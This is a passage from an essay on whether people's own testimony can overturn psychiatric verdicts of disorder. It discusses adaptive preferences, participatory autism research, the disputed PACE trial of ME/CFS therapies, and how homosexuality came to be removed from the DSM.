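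Ruth, who stays at home on Fridays with a book, might be like the fox. Perhaps she wanted company at twenty, her colleagues left her out, and over the years she came to find parties tedious. Or perhaps she learned from going to plenty of parties that she disliked them. She would say the same thing either way. According to Elster, preferences formed by learning tend to last, while adaptive ones tend to reverse when the options change. If her colleagues began to welcome her and she soon came to love their company, that would suggest her earlier preference had been adaptive.

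The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, accepts the problem but thinks Elster's definition covers far too much. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Other children want to fly like birds or play professional basketball, and give up the idea when they find they can't. All of them have done what the fox did, and most are better off for it. Under Elster's definition, one could therefore accuse almost any contented adult of adaptation.

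Nussbaum's solution is to look at what people have stopped wanting. It is harmless to stop wanting opera, but not to stop wanting food, safety or equal standing, because people have a right to these things. She discusses Sen's example of a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. In the survey, 45.6% of widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows in India tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. Sen concluded that quiet acceptance of deprivation distorts how much dissatisfaction people express.

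The gap is striking, but Nussbaum's account of the survey compares what these widows said with what is known about widows in general, and reports no examination of the women themselves. Sen argued in his editorial that if reported illness were the measure, the United States would look less healthy than the Indian state of Kerala, and Kerala less healthy than Bihar, where health care provision is much worse. Later evidence is mixed. Kerala has continued to report more illness, and *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants* gives a rate of 294 per 1,000 people there in 2018, against 79 for India as a whole. Better schooling and more clinics may have taught people in Kerala to recognise illness, as Sen supposes, but they also live longer, and older people have more illness to report.

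Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) tested Sen's idea in *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?* by looking at who reports poor health. If deprivation generally kept people from noticing illness, disadvantaged Indians should report less of it, but they tended to report more. They may still have failed to notice many illnesses, as the diagnostic tests in Onur and Velamuri's study suggest, but deprivation had not stopped them from reporting poor health. Adaptation therefore has to be demonstrated in a particular group and cannot be inferred from poverty or restriction alone.

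Nussbaum's best example comes from a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, where she talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they had apparently felt no anger about this and had not thought of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When Nussbaum asked what the biggest change had been, they answered at once that they were cleaner now. She adds that they would not choose to go back.

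One could object that these women had never preferred dirty water. They knew no other way to live, and they wanted a different one once they learned of it. On this reading, they needed information rather than correction of their desires. This is a good objection, and it limits what the example can prove about endorsement, because tolerating something is different from endorsing it on reflection. But it also makes the case for outside criteria easier to accept, since a health worker could have known the water was unsafe while the women were still content with it.

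Nussbaum rejects the idea that what people want is irrelevant to what is good for them, and she gives weight to the women's later testimony that they were happy with the change. She also quotes Jawaharlal Nehru, who wrote from a British prison that he and most other Indians had once accepted British rule as natural and developed "the mentality of a good country-house servant". Nehru included himself in the diagnosis, which makes the charge that they had adapted to British rule far more credible than it would be from a stranger. But people can also adapt to the programme that changed them. Their later view deserves more trust than their earlier one if they are free to go back and choose not to.

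Few people dispute the value of clean water, but for many labelled groups the dispute is about whether the thing they are supposed to have given up is valuable. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that calling disabled people's contentment adaptive assumes that disability is bad. Nussbaum's list of central goods can identify a harmful adaptation only if the list is right about the case in hand. A critic who included heterosexual marriage among the central goods would have to call every happy gay man's contentment adaptive.

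### Those who cannot speak and those who need the diagnosis

A practical argument for outside criteria is that some members of a labelled group cannot testify. The American manual divides autism into three levels of severity, and according to Bošnjak, most people at the third level cannot speak. If the profession withdrew a verdict because articulate members of a group rejected it, a selection effect would distort the decision, because the people heard from differ from those not heard from. Hughes (2020), in *Does the heterogeneity of autism undermine the neurodiversity paradigm?*, reports that some parents, researchers and autistic people accuse campaigners of presenting a sanitised picture and drawing resources away from those worst affected. Hughes himself argues that some forms of autism are harmful in ways that discrimination cannot wholly explain.

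The argument succeeds against anyone who would let the most fluent speakers decide for all. But when a person can't speak, a parent or a clinician has to apply the outside criterion by judging how that person is faring. Either one has their own interests and may misread the signs. An autistic adult who shares some of the person's sensitivities might read them better. Differences within a group can also be a reason to divide the category instead of keeping one verdict for everybody. Wakefield and his co-authors propose this for autism, keeping severe autism as a disorder and dropping the milder forms. Bošnjak thinks nobody can draw that line clearly and would assess harm in the milder cases one person at a time, which would give each person's testimony considerable weight again.

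The other practical argument concerns insurance. Smith, in *A Critique and Refinement of the Wakefieldian Concept of Disorder*, points out that American insurers consult the diagnostic manual when they decide whether a patient should receive assistance. A campaign that gets a diagnosis removed may therefore take treatment away from people with the condition who never joined the campaign. Those who suffer most could lose the most, and they may have had the least energy to take part.

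Many labelled groups have seen this danger and asked to keep a diagnosis while changing its meaning. Transgender organisations pressed the World Health Organization to stop classing their members as mentally ill, but many wanted to keep a diagnosis so that people could still obtain hormones and surgery. The WHO moved the diagnosis from the chapter on mental disorders to one on sexual health in the eleventh edition of its International Classification of Diseases. Hughes explains that autistic campaigners generally reject the word "disorder" but keep "disability", which they take to describe a mismatch between a person and a society that does not accommodate them. But Mad in America's *Neurodiversity*, written by critics of psychiatric diagnosis, criticises parts of the neurodiversity movement for not challenging the validity of the diagnosis.

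Access to care is a strong reason for caution about how and when to withdraw a diagnosis, but it is not evidence that a condition is a disorder. Doctors look after pregnant women without calling pregnancy a disease. *What is a mental disorder?* similarly argues that people whose conditions may be differences rather than disorders can still suffer and may need support and treatment. If insurers will pay only for disorders, one can change either the classification or the insurers' rules. Keeping a verdict for the sake of funding also fits poorly with the rest of the case for outside criteria, because who pays for care is not part of either of Wakefield's tests.

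### What it takes to override an endorsement

A patient's testimony and a doctor's diagnosis often do not conflict. If a woman says that she would keep the voice she hears, and her doctor says that it results from a dysfunction, both can be right, because she is describing what she values and he is describing how the voice arises. To conclude that she does not really want to keep it, the doctor needs a further argument, which Wakefield's definition does not provide.

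That argument must start from something the woman does not know or cannot judge, supported by evidence independent of her disagreement. A blood-pressure reading easily meets this condition, but a claim that she lacks insight meets it only if psychiatrists can detect the impairment without relying on her refusal to agree. The doctor must also show that the voice does her harm that would remain if other people stopped fearing or shunning her, and he must be able to defend calling it harm to someone who doesn't share his values.

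If he says instead that she has merely adapted, he should be able to name the option she lacked and show that people like her change their minds when they get it. Evidence from people who have lived both ways and can still choose between them would help. He should also be willing to apply the same test to contented people without a diagnosis, including himself. The health workers in Andhra Pradesh could have met these demands, because the water was unsafe whatever anyone thought of it, and the women did not want to go back. A psychiatrist in 1965 who put a gay man's contentment down to adaptation would have struggled to meet them. Much of the harm he could point to came from employers and the police, and any patient who had tried marriage and left it for a man would have been evidence against him.

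## The view that testimony should be tested in shared research

Some philosophers and researchers think that members of a labelled group notice things outsiders miss, so their testimony is a good source of hypotheses. They think it deserves more weight once those hypotheses have survived tests that both sides accepted in advance. For example, one contented gay patient would not have changed a psychiatrist's view of homosexuality in 1965, but a hundred might have, if someone had collected their cases fairly and the psychiatrist had agreed beforehand that they would count. Researchers usually organise such tests as participatory research, in which members of the studied group help to choose questions, design studies and interpret results.

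### Patients on the committee

*Participatory Interactive Objectivity in Psychiatry*, by the philosopher Tekin (2022), starts with the revision that produced DSM-5, the 2013 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. Patients, carers, philosophers and some clinicians asked the association to include patients in the revision. The task force in charge refused, answering that subjective reports vary from person to person and so cannot yield definitive criteria. It suggested that patients could comment on an online forum open to the general public. Autistic activists had some informal influence on the autism criteria, but Tekin found no patients in the published membership of any task force or working group, from the first edition to DSM-5.

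Tekin thinks the task force wrongly equated objectivity with excluding first-person reports and with agreement among experts. But psychiatrists already rely on patients' reports, and they disagree among themselves. She builds on the philosopher Helen Longino's view that scientists become more objective by exposing their claims to criticism from people with different assumptions, as in peer review. Longino left the final decisions to scientists, but Tekin would put patients on the task force and its working groups, where they and the psychiatrists would examine each other's hypotheses and evidence.

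Her best example concerns schizophrenia. One symptom in the manual, as she describes it, is a lack of interest in social relationships, but patients report that they intensely want relationships and feel unable to start or build them. As with Ruth's quiet Fridays, a clinician who sees only the withdrawal may wrongly record that the patient doesn't want company. Researchers can test the patients' account, because people who want company should feel lonely without it and welcome help finding it.

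Tekin does not expect patients and psychiatrists to reach consensus. She says they must agree in advance on norms for settling disputes, but she does not specify those norms beyond mutual trust and openness to criticism. This is a large gap, because if the committee votes, the result depends on how many seats each side has, and if it defers to a certain kind of evidence, the result depends on who chose that kind of evidence.

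Other writers doubt that patients need professionals on the committee. In *Engines of alternative objectivity*, Blencowe, Brigstocke and Noorani (2015) studied the Hearing Voices Movement, a network of self-help groups in more than 26 countries. Members compare when their voices began, what triggers them and what the voices say, and they try out each other's ways of coping. Blencowe and colleagues consider this pooling of experience a form of objectivity, because the resulting knowledge no longer belongs to one person. They call randomised trials, which assign people to treatments by chance, "woefully inadequate" for assessing such groups.

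Comparing accounts in a group can correct some mistakes. A woman who blames her tablets for a voice may learn that others heard similar voices before taking any. But these groups seem better at producing hypotheses than at testing them, because people they don't help may stop coming, and members who all assume that voices carry a message are unlikely to discover that some don't.

### How AASPIRE works

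The Academic Autism Spectrum Partnership in Research and Education (AASPIRE) has worked out the practical details of shared research. Christina Nicolaidis, a physician whose son is autistic, and Dora Raymaker, an autistic adult who later became a systems scientist, have run it together since 2006. *AASPIRE Practice-Based Guidelines for the Inclusion of Autistic Adults in Research*, by Nicolaidis, Raymaker and colleagues, describes the partnership's methods.

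An AASPIRE project begins with written descriptions of what each partner will do and how much say they will have. AASPIRE chooses autistic partners for particular kinds of experience, such as living in a group home, rather than at random, just as a research team would choose a statistician for relevant skills. Since 2007 the team has met by text chat, which suits many autistic partners and gives the others some experience of communicating in a way they find less natural. The partners co-author the resulting papers. For one project that included people who read with difficulty, the team set a plain-language version beside each paragraph of the draft and went through it with them.

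Much of the team's time goes into questionnaires. Researchers like to use ones that earlier studies have validated, but those studies were usually of the general population, of children or of carers. AASPIRE proceeds as follows:

1. The academics show autistic partners the standard questionnaires on a topic, and the partners choose the one that captures it best.
2. The partners point out wording that would cause serious problems, such as vague terms or prejudiced assumptions about disability.
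3. The team rewrites only those items and tries to keep the meaning, the number of items and the scoring, so that results stay comparable with earlier ones.
4. The team gives the new version to autistic people and checks its reliability and validity again.

Some partners, for example, found "most of the time" too vague and wanted percentages, which made other partners uncomfortable. The team settled on a picture of a cylinder 80% full. The fourth step is a test that both sides can accept because a rewritten questionnaire might fail it. Nicolaidis and colleagues report that the adapted versions have generally done well, though only a comparison with the originals could show that they are better.

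AASPIRE has also used data to correct its partners' own preferences. Autistic adults preferred online surveys to telephone calls or meetings, so AASPIRE used online surveys, but then found too few people with little education in its sample. It added in-person interviews and software that reads questions aloud. When someone cannot answer even with help, a supporter fills in a separate survey that distinguishes facts about the person from the supporter's own opinions.

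Early reviewers of AASPIRE's grant proposals asked whether autistic adults had enough "insight" to take part in interviews. When the team showed that autistic partners were already doing research, reviewers often assumed that these partners could not be "truly disabled". Reviewers who reason this way cannot learn from a successful partnership that disabled people can do research, because they take the success as proof that the partners are not truly disabled.

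The guidelines draw on the team's own records and memories, including the minutes of 119 meetings. The team could not reach all the partners who had left. The guidelines show that such research is feasible, but they do not compare it with research by academics alone on the same questions.

### A trial of patients' beliefs about exercise

Chronic fatigue syndrome, or myalgic encephalomyelitis (ME/CFS), causes disabling fatigue that typically gets worse after exertion, so many patients ration their activity. An influential theory held that this was a mistake because no major disease was keeping them ill. It held that they had lost fitness through inactivity, mistook the normal discomfort of exercise for a sign of disease, and became afraid to exercise, which made them even less fit. Under this theory, patients did feel ill, but their reason for resting was a false belief.

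The PACE trial, which recruited its first patient in 2005, compared two therapies based on this theory with one that patients preferred. White, Chalder and Sharpe (2015), in *The planning, implementation and publication of a complex intervention trial*, explain that the charity Action for ME helped to design the trial. Its surveys had suggested that members found "pacing", or living within the limits of the illness, most helpful. The researchers added a pacing therapy, developed it with the charity, and gave the charity's chief executive a place on the management committee. Other patient organisations opposed the trial from the start.

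The researchers randomly assigned 641 adults from six clinics in England and Scotland to four groups. Everyone saw a specialist doctor. One group received nothing more, while the other three were offered up to 15 sessions of pacing, graded exercise or cognitive behaviour therapy, in which therapists encouraged patients to question their fears about activity. After 52 weeks the patients rated their own fatigue and physical function. Pacing did no better than the doctor alone, but patients who had received graded exercise or cognitive behaviour therapy reported significantly more improvement than the rest. A later paper reported that 22% of patients in each of these two groups had recovered, compared with 7% of those who received medical care alone.

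So the results of a test that one patient organisation had helped to design contradicted what its members had said. A defender of shared research would normally have to accept those results, but the researchers had changed the threshold for success.

### The missing protocol results

In 2007 the PACE researchers published a protocol that defined improvement and recovery. To count as recovered, a patient had to score at least 85 out of 100 for physical function and meet several other criteria. The recovery paper lowered the physical function threshold to 60. Patients could enter the trial with a score of 65, so someone could get worse and still meet this part of the definition.

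In March 2014 Alem Matthees, a patient in Australia, asked Queen Mary University of London for the figures needed to apply the original definitions. Stevens & Bolton's *Disclosure of clinical trial data ordered* says he wanted an anonymised spreadsheet with one row per participant. The university refused, and WAMES's *Government orders release of PACE trial data* reports that researchers feared a "vocal minority" of patients would try to identify the people in it. The Information Commissioner, who enforces Britain's freedom of information law, ordered the release in October 2015 (ICO's *Queen Mary University of London* (2015)). The university appealed and lost in August 2016. Its own statement says that it had argued for controlled and confidential access, and that the decision went against it by two votes to one. Earlier in 2016 the Commissioner had let the university reject another person's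 request, for the trial's fitness results, as vexatious (ICO's *Decision notice* (2016)).

Matthees then joined a group of academics and patient advocates to reanalyse the data. Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome*, set the results under the protocol's definitions against the published ones:

| | Cognitive behaviour therapy | Graded exercise | Medical care alone |
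|---|---|---|---|
| Improved, published definition | 59% | 61% | 45% |
| Improved, protocol definition | 20% | 21% | 10% |
| Recovered, published definition | 22% | 22% | 7% |
| Recovered, protocol definition | 7% | 4% | 3% |

The differences in recovery under the protocol are small enough to be due to chance. The result for improvement is less clear. Twice as many patients improved with either therapy as without, and if the therapies did nothing, the probability of a gap at least this large would be 0.015 for cognitive behaviour therapy and 0.010 for exercise. Researchers who make several comparisons have to set a stricter threshold than the usual 0.05. Wilshire and colleagues divided 0.05 by the protocol's six planned comparisons, which gives a threshold of 0.008 that neither therapy meets. Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019), in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*,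 reply that the right number of comparisons is two, which gives 0.025, and both therapies meet that threshold. The protocol named no method of correction, so it doesn't settle which number is right. The reanalysis is much more damaging to the claim that a fifth of patients recovered than to the claim that the therapies helped somewhat.

Wilshire and colleagues also doubt the ratings themselves. Patients knew which therapy they were getting, and those given exercise or cognitive behaviour therapy had manuals that described it as effective. Patients in the exercise group walked 10–12% further in six minutes than those who had medical care alone, but neither therapy significantly improved fitness or reduced lost working days or benefit claims. Sharpe and colleagues answer that, before treatment began, patients had found pacing about as credible as exercise and more credible than cognitive behaviour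 therapy, yet pacing did worst. This is a good reply to the charge that patients simply reported what they expected at the outset, but a weaker one to the charge that the therapists and manuals changed their expectations afterwards.

Both sides in this dispute rely on testimony. The PACE researchers' main results are patients' ratings of themselves, and the critics, several of them patients or patient advocates, want to discount those ratings. Some patients say in surveys that graded exercise did not help them. Sharpe and colleagues suggest two explanations, either of which could be true. The patients who answer surveys may differ from those in the trial, or therapists outside the trial may have pushed people too fast.

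The PACE researchers maintain that independent committees approved their changes to the main outcomes, and that they made the changes before analysing any data. Wilshire and Kindlon (2019), in *Response*, say that they regard a protocol as a contract, while the PACE researchers treat it as a preliminary plan. On recovery, at least, the critics have the better argument. Agreeing on a test in advance protects both sides only if neither can later change what counts as passing, even for honest reasons.

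### What NICE changed

In 2007 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England, recommended both graded exercise therapy and cognitive behaviour therapy for ME/CFS. Under its 2021 guideline, as quoted by Action for ME, clinicians should not offer any programme "that uses fixed incremental increases in physical activity or exercise". They may offer cognitive behaviour therapy only to help people manage their symptoms.

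There were other reasons besides the reanalysis. NICE's draft evidence review, *Non Pharmacological interventions for people with ME/CFS* (2021), covered both how well treatments worked and what patients had experienced. In a letter to the health department, NICE (2021) explained that because of patients' criticisms, it had stressed in the draft guideline that cognitive behaviour therapy is not a treatment or cure for the illness.

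Peter White, who helped lead PACE, objected in Disability Talk's *Chronic fatigue guidelines scrap ME exercise therapy advice* (2021) that the guideline seemed to teach patients to live with the illness instead of recovering from it. He also said there was little evidence for the energy management it recommended. *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence* adds that the committee preferred surveys and interviews to trial data when it assessed harm. It also says the committee defined graded exercise by fixed increases, although therapists in the trials had negotiated the pace with patients.

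The PACE trial's evidence on harm is unclear. White and colleagues report no significant differences between groups on any measure of safety. Wilshire and colleagues count serious adverse events in 8% of the exercise group, compared with 4% of the group given medical care alone, and call the difference significant. But *A scoping review of 'Pacing' for management of Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* notes that physical function got worse in 25% of the pacing group and 11% of the exercise group. The participants had mild to moderate illness, so the trial provides little evidence about severely ill patients who report that exercise made them worse.

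Experts were still divided in 2025. NICE's advice stood, but in December 2024 Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, had dropped a planned update of its own review. It kept the 2019 version, which found that exercise probably reduces fatigue. In August 2025 DecodeME, a genetic study that patients helped to run, reported eight regions of the genome associated with ME/CFS. These findings are evidence that biology contributes to the illness, but they don't show whether exercise helps.

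### Where the distress came from

In *Removing transgender identity from the classification of mental disorders*, a study for the World Health Organization, Robles and colleagues (2016) dealt more directly with a verdict of disorder, the classing of transgender people as mentally ill. The WHO was revising its classification at the time and later dropped this verdict. Activists said that the distress many transgender people felt, which seemed to support the verdict, came mostly from how others treated them. The study tested this claim in Mexico City.

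Robles and colleagues interviewed 250 transgender adults at a public clinic about their adolescence. They asked about participants' sense of a mismatch between their gender and their body, their distress, their difficulties at home, at school and at work, and any rejection or violence. Because of their gender, 76% had experienced rejection and 63% violence, most often from their own families. The researchers then calculated which of these factors predicted distress and difficulties when the others were held constant. The mismatch itself predicted very little, but the odds of distress or difficulties were about 2.3 to 8.2 times higher for people who had experienced rejection, depending on the outcome, and 2 to 4 times higher for those who had experienced violence.

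The result supports the activists, but less decisively than it may appear. Everyone in the sample had experienced the mismatch, so it could not explain why some suffered more than others, even if it added to everyone's suffering. The quarter who reported no rejection are the most informative participants, but they were a small group.

Memory is another difficulty, since people who remember a miserable adolescence may also remember more rejection. Most participants were transgender women, and all attended the same clinic. The researchers also could not hide anyone's history from those who reported the distress, whereas Evelyn Hooker, in the 1950s, did not tell her expert judges which men were gay.

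Geoffrey Reed, the senior author, also directed the revision of the mental disorders chapter, and the WHO's working group had already proposed moving the diagnosis out of that chapter. The study therefore tested a proposal that its designers were inclined to favour. Even so, the proposal would have been much harder to defend if the mismatch had predicted distress strongly and rejection had not.

### Token partners and chosen partners

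Research can be participatory in name only. *A comprehensive mapping review of participatory autism research over a 22-year period* found that a third of the studies included no autistic people and fewer than 1% had co-researchers with complex support needs. One of AASPIRE's partners had been angry that another project, which had promised an equal partnership, gave her no power to make decisions. Rose and Beresford (2024), in *PPI in psychiatry and the problem of knowledge*, think that patient involvement in psychiatry has also failed, leaving patients "tinkering at the edges", because conventional researchers kept their own assumptions about what counts as knowledge.

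Real partnership has dangers too. Researchers can use patients' knowledge to make a service look better without improving it, and *Needs and Experiences in Psychiatric Treatment (NEPT)* raises this worry about projects like its own. They can also choose partners who are likely to agree with them. AASPIRE looks for partners who share a long-term vision and for non-autistic colleagues who value autistic people's insights, which helps a team work together but probably excludes the people most likely to dispute its findings. Action for ME's place on the PACE committee did not commit the groups that had opposed the trial, and nobody had asked them to accept its result in advance. Patients can also take control of a process, and NICE's critics believe something like that happened in 2021. One partial safeguard is to recruit known opponents from each side and have them sign the same protocol.

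Even a perfect study would leave some disagreements unresolved. If all the distress in Mexico City had come from the mismatch itself, the WHO would still have had to decide whether distress that hormones or surgery might relieve was a mental disorder or just a reason for treatment. The PACE researchers could measure physical function, but they could not learn from those measurements how much function a recovered person needs, or whether recovery has to include going back to work. Patients have a strong claim to help settle such questions before a trial begins, because the answers depend on what they want from treatment.

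Tekin defends including patients because it improves knowledge. *Measuring the impact of participatory research in psychiatry* warns that the search for justifications of this kind can obscure ethical ones. If committees with patients were shown to write no better diagnostic criteria than committees without them, Tekin's argument would fail, but patients could still reasonably ask for a seat because they have to live with the diagnoses.

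## What overturned the verdict on homosexuality: testimony, data or protest

In February 1973, gay activists put their case to the committee in charge of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. Ten months later the association stopped listing homosexuality as a disorder. By then the activists had disrupted several of its meetings and brought the committee a good deal of research, so it is not obvious how much their testimony contributed to the decision.

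### Patients and prisoners

The first edition of the manual, in 1952, listed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second, in 1968, as a "sexual deviation". Drescher (2015) explains in *Out of DSM* that psychiatrists had drawn their conclusions from people who sought treatment, and that some other theorists had studied prisoners. The psychoanalysts Irving Bieber and Charles Socarides attributed homosexuality to faulty upbringing and claimed to have cured it. Their colleagues widely believed them, though nobody ever properly verified the cures.

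This was a selection effect. A gay man who was content with his life had no reason to see a psychiatrist about it, and he had good legal reason to keep quiet. A psychiatrist could therefore treat gay men for thirty years and hardly ever meet a contented one. Heterosexuality would also look like an illness to doctors who met heterosexuals only in clinics and prisons.

In the 1940s, Alfred Kinsey surveyed thousands of people who were not patients. According to *The removal of pluto from the class of planets* (Zachar and Kendler, 2012), he found that 37% of men reported some homosexual activity, which suggested that it might be a normal variation. But common conditions can still be illnesses, and Kinsey had not examined anyone's mental health.

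### Hooker's thirty pairs

Evelyn Hooker, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, came to study homosexuality through a former student, Sam From, who introduced her to his gay friends in the 1940s. According to an obituary in Herek's *Evelyn Hooker, Ph.D*, From told her that the men had let her see them as they were, and that it was now her scientific duty to study people like them. She won a government grant in 1953.

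Hooker (1957), in *The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual*, tested the prevailing opinion that persistent homosexual behaviour in an adult is "a symptom of a severe emotional disorder". She took this opinion from a 1955 report by a group of psychiatrists. She recruited gay men through the Mattachine Society, an early gay organisation, whose members volunteered and persuaded friends to join them. She recruited heterosexual men from community groups, whose leaders vouched for each man as heterosexual and well adjusted.

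Hooker turned away anyone who was in therapy, and five men from each group who seemed considerably disturbed. She also rejected four married men who turned out to have had extensive homosexual experience. She matched each of the remaining 30 gay men with a heterosexual man of similar age, IQ and education.

All 60 men took the Rorschach test, in which a person describes what he sees in a series of inkblots. Many clinicians thought it the best measure of personality as a whole, and they also used it to diagnose homosexuality. Hooker removed everything that could identify the men except their ages, shuffled the records and gave them to two experts. Each expert rated every man from 1 (superior adjustment) to 5 (maladjusted), with 3 as the average for the general population. A third expert did the same with stories the men had told about pictures. Out of 30 men in each group, the judges rated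 the following numbers as average or better:

| | Gay men | Heterosexual men |
|---|---|---|
| First inkblot judge | 22 | 23 |
| Second inkblot judge | 22 | 19 |
| Picture-story judge | 24 | 26 |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. Hooker then gave the inkblot judges the records in their matched pairs and asked them to pick out the gay man in each. A judge who guessed would get about 15 of the 30 pairs right. One judge got 17 and the other 18.

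One of the gay men had taught in colleges for years, but his career ended within minutes when the police caught him with another man in what they considered suspicious circumstances. The first inkblot judge gave him the top rating, and the second gave him the second-highest and added, "I think he is heterosexual."

### One healthy man is enough

Critics objected that men recruited through a gay organisation might be happier than most gay men and eager to prove it, which is probably true. But the heterosexual men had been recommended as well adjusted, so the selection favoured both groups, and we cannot learn much from either about gay or heterosexual men in general.

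The ratings were also noisy enough that they could easily hide a real difference between the groups. The two inkblot judges gave the same rating to 19 of the 60 men and came within one step of each other on 42. Hooker called this high agreement, but if the judges had assigned the same numbers of each rating at random, they would have agreed exactly on about 13 men and come within one step on about 35.

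The judge of the picture stories usually knew which men were gay, because most of the gay men told an openly homosexual story about at least one picture. Some men may also have been recognisable from their inkblot responses. Both judges were right about 12 of the pairs and both were wrong about only seven, and Hooker thought that some of the records were easy to recognise. Molldrem (2021) points out in *Beyond the Depathologization of Homosexuality* that Hooker wrote a year later that some kinds of homosexual record could be distinguished "with certainty".

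These faults would be serious if Hooker had claimed that gay men are on average as healthy as other men. But she was testing the much stronger claim that homosexuality is always a symptom of severe disorder, and as she pointed out, a single healthy gay man refutes that. Both inkblot judges put 14 of the 30 gay men in the top two ratings. Some of the 14 may have been lucky, but it is hard to believe that all of them were severely disturbed and that two experts missed it every time. If the test was that poor, clinicians should not have been using it to diagnose homosexuality either.

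A critic could still say, as Hooker acknowledged, that homosexuality is itself a pathology, however well a gay man functions otherwise. No study of gay men's adjustment could refute this claim, because it makes the verdict true by definition.

From had told Hooker, in effect, that he and his friends were not ill. A psychiatrist of the time would have discounted this testimony. Hooker turned it into a prediction that the judges could have contradicted, and the judges did not use the gay men's opinions of their own health in their ratings.

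### The readers of *Arena Three*

In Britain, lesbian activists made a policy of supplying such volunteers. Spandler and Carr (2020), in *A history of lesbian politics and the psy professions*, describe the Minorities Research Group, which published the magazine *Arena Three* from 1964. The group knew that researchers had mostly studied psychiatric patients, so it encouraged its readers to volunteer as "normal" subjects. Several researchers approached it for volunteers. One, the psychologist June Hopkins, used the inkblot test and found lesbians no more neurotic than heterosexual women, and possibly more independent.

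Other results were mixed, and some of the studies were unpleasant. Diana Chapman, a member of the group, volunteered as a research subject at a London psychiatric hospital and went through psychological, hormonal and physical tests meant to find out whether lesbians' bodies differed from other women's. The activists reasoned that researchers would probably do this work anyway and that it was better to have some influence over it.

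The activists took a risk because they could not control the findings, and that made a favourable result stronger evidence. But women who subscribed to a lesbian magazine were not a typical sample of lesbians. The activists had replaced a selection effect that made lesbians look ill with one that probably made them look well. Several of the researchers also turned out to be lesbian or bisexual.

According to Drescher, American psychiatrists mostly ignored this research and were openly hostile to Kinsey. The 1968 edition of the manual, published 11 years after Hooker's paper, still listed homosexuality.

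### A microphone and a mask

The protests began at the association's 1970 meeting in San Francisco. *Homosexuality and American Psychiatry* (Bayer, 1987) describes them in detail. Gay activists and feminists shouted through a talk on aversive conditioning, a treatment meant to make homosexual desire unpleasant, and the session broke up in chaos. One doctor called for the police to shoot the protesters. Afterwards a sympathetic psychiatrist, Kent Robinson, told the head of the programme committee that the activists wanted their own panel the following year and might otherwise disrupt the whole meeting. The committee head quickly agreed to the panel.

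The activists got their panel in Washington in 1971, but they also disrupted the meeting. Frank Kameny, an astronomer who had lost a government job because he was gay, seized a microphone at a formal gathering and declared war on psychiatry. He then spoke on the panel, titled "Lifestyles of Non-Patient Homosexuals". (Drescher calls it "Gay is Good" and lists the activist Barbara Gittings as a speaker, though Bayer does not.) Bayer thinks that psychiatrists who disagreed with the panel either stayed away or were too intimidated to speak. At the end of the convention, Kameny and a colleague asked a member of the manual committee to have homosexuality deleted, but the request had little effect.

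In 1972, in Dallas, Kameny and Gittings appeared with two sympathetic psychiatrists and a man in a rubber Halloween mask. "I am a homosexual. I am a psychiatrist," the masked man said. He told the audience that more than 200 gay psychiatrists were attending the convention and that some belonged to a secret social group, the Gay-PA. The speaker was John Fryer, whom the University of Pennsylvania had forced out of his psychiatric training when it discovered he was gay, and he did not reveal his role until 22 years later, according to Psychiatric News' *Courageous Actions Led to Removal of Homosexuality as a Diagnosis in DSM* (2019).

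Fryer said psychiatrists had heard so little from people like him because only those with little to lose would speak openly, and "if you have little to lose, you won't be listened to". The mask let him speak even though he had a great deal to lose. Although his listeners could not check his story, they had no grounds to dismiss him as an outsider who knew nothing about psychiatry. Anyone who took the manual literally had to accept that 200 of the colleagues at the convention were mentally disordered.

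### Spitzer changes his mind

Robert Spitzer, a New York psychiatrist, sat on the committee responsible for the manual. He had shared the general view of homosexuality. According to Columbia Magazine, he later told Drescher that nearly everyone in the field had considered it "a very severe illness". In October 1972, activists interrupted a conference of behaviour therapists that he was attending. Their arguments impressed him, and he promised one of them, Ronald Gold, a hearing before the committee and a debate at the next convention. Many of Gold's fellow activists were unhappy because they thought addressing the committee meant accepting its authority.

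Charles Silverstein, who worked at a counselling centre for gay and bisexual people, presented the case on 8 February 1973. He went through the research of Hooker, Kinsey and others. He also described how officials used the diagnosis. New York's taxi commission, for example, had required a gay driver to have a psychiatric evaluation twice a year. Then he told the committee what it was like to grow up hearing that your love for other people was sick, and to wonder, "How could anybody love me?"

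No member of the committee was an expert on homosexuality, and much of the research was new to them. Bayer reports that the sober, professional manner of the presentation impressed them most. One member, Heinz Lehmann, later said that he too might have voted to keep the diagnosis if he had not heard the gay leaders and the committee's discussions. He said the psychiatrists who did vote that way "didn't have new information."

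Spitzer was still undecided in May, when almost a thousand people came to the debate he had organised in Honolulu. Gold then took him to a party of the Gay-PA without warning anyone. Some of the guests wanted him to leave, since he could have ruined their careers, but Gold persuaded them to talk to him. Within a month Spitzer had drafted a proposal to remove homosexuality from the manual.

### Distress or impairment

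Spitzer (1973), in *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance*, argued as follows:

1. A condition is a psychiatric disorder only if it regularly causes distress to the person, or regularly goes with a general impairment in how the person functions socially.
2. Many gay people are satisfied with their orientation and function well.
3. So homosexuality by itself is not a psychiatric disorder.

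Many psychiatrists thought heterosexuality was the best way for a person to function, and that anything less was a disorder. Spitzer replied that by this standard the manual would also have to list celibacy, religious fanaticism and vegetarianism. He added that he was not calling homosexuality normal or as valuable as heterosexuality. He also proposed a replacement diagnosis for people distressed by their orientation.

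The first premise gave testimony a formal place in the diagnosis. Clinicians find out whether someone is distressed mainly by asking, so a gay man's testimony now counted as evidence against a disorder if he accepted his orientation and for one if he rejected it. Bayer records that this astonished opponents, who believed that a lack of distress often showed how deep the pathology went. Their reasoning was as circular as treating a patient's denial of illness as a lack of insight.

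Spitzer's criterion depends heavily on the word "regularly", which he did not define. He wrote that "a significant proportion" of homosexuals are satisfied with their orientation, and also that a significant proportion are quite bothered by it. A reader could fairly ask why the second group's distress did not count as regular.

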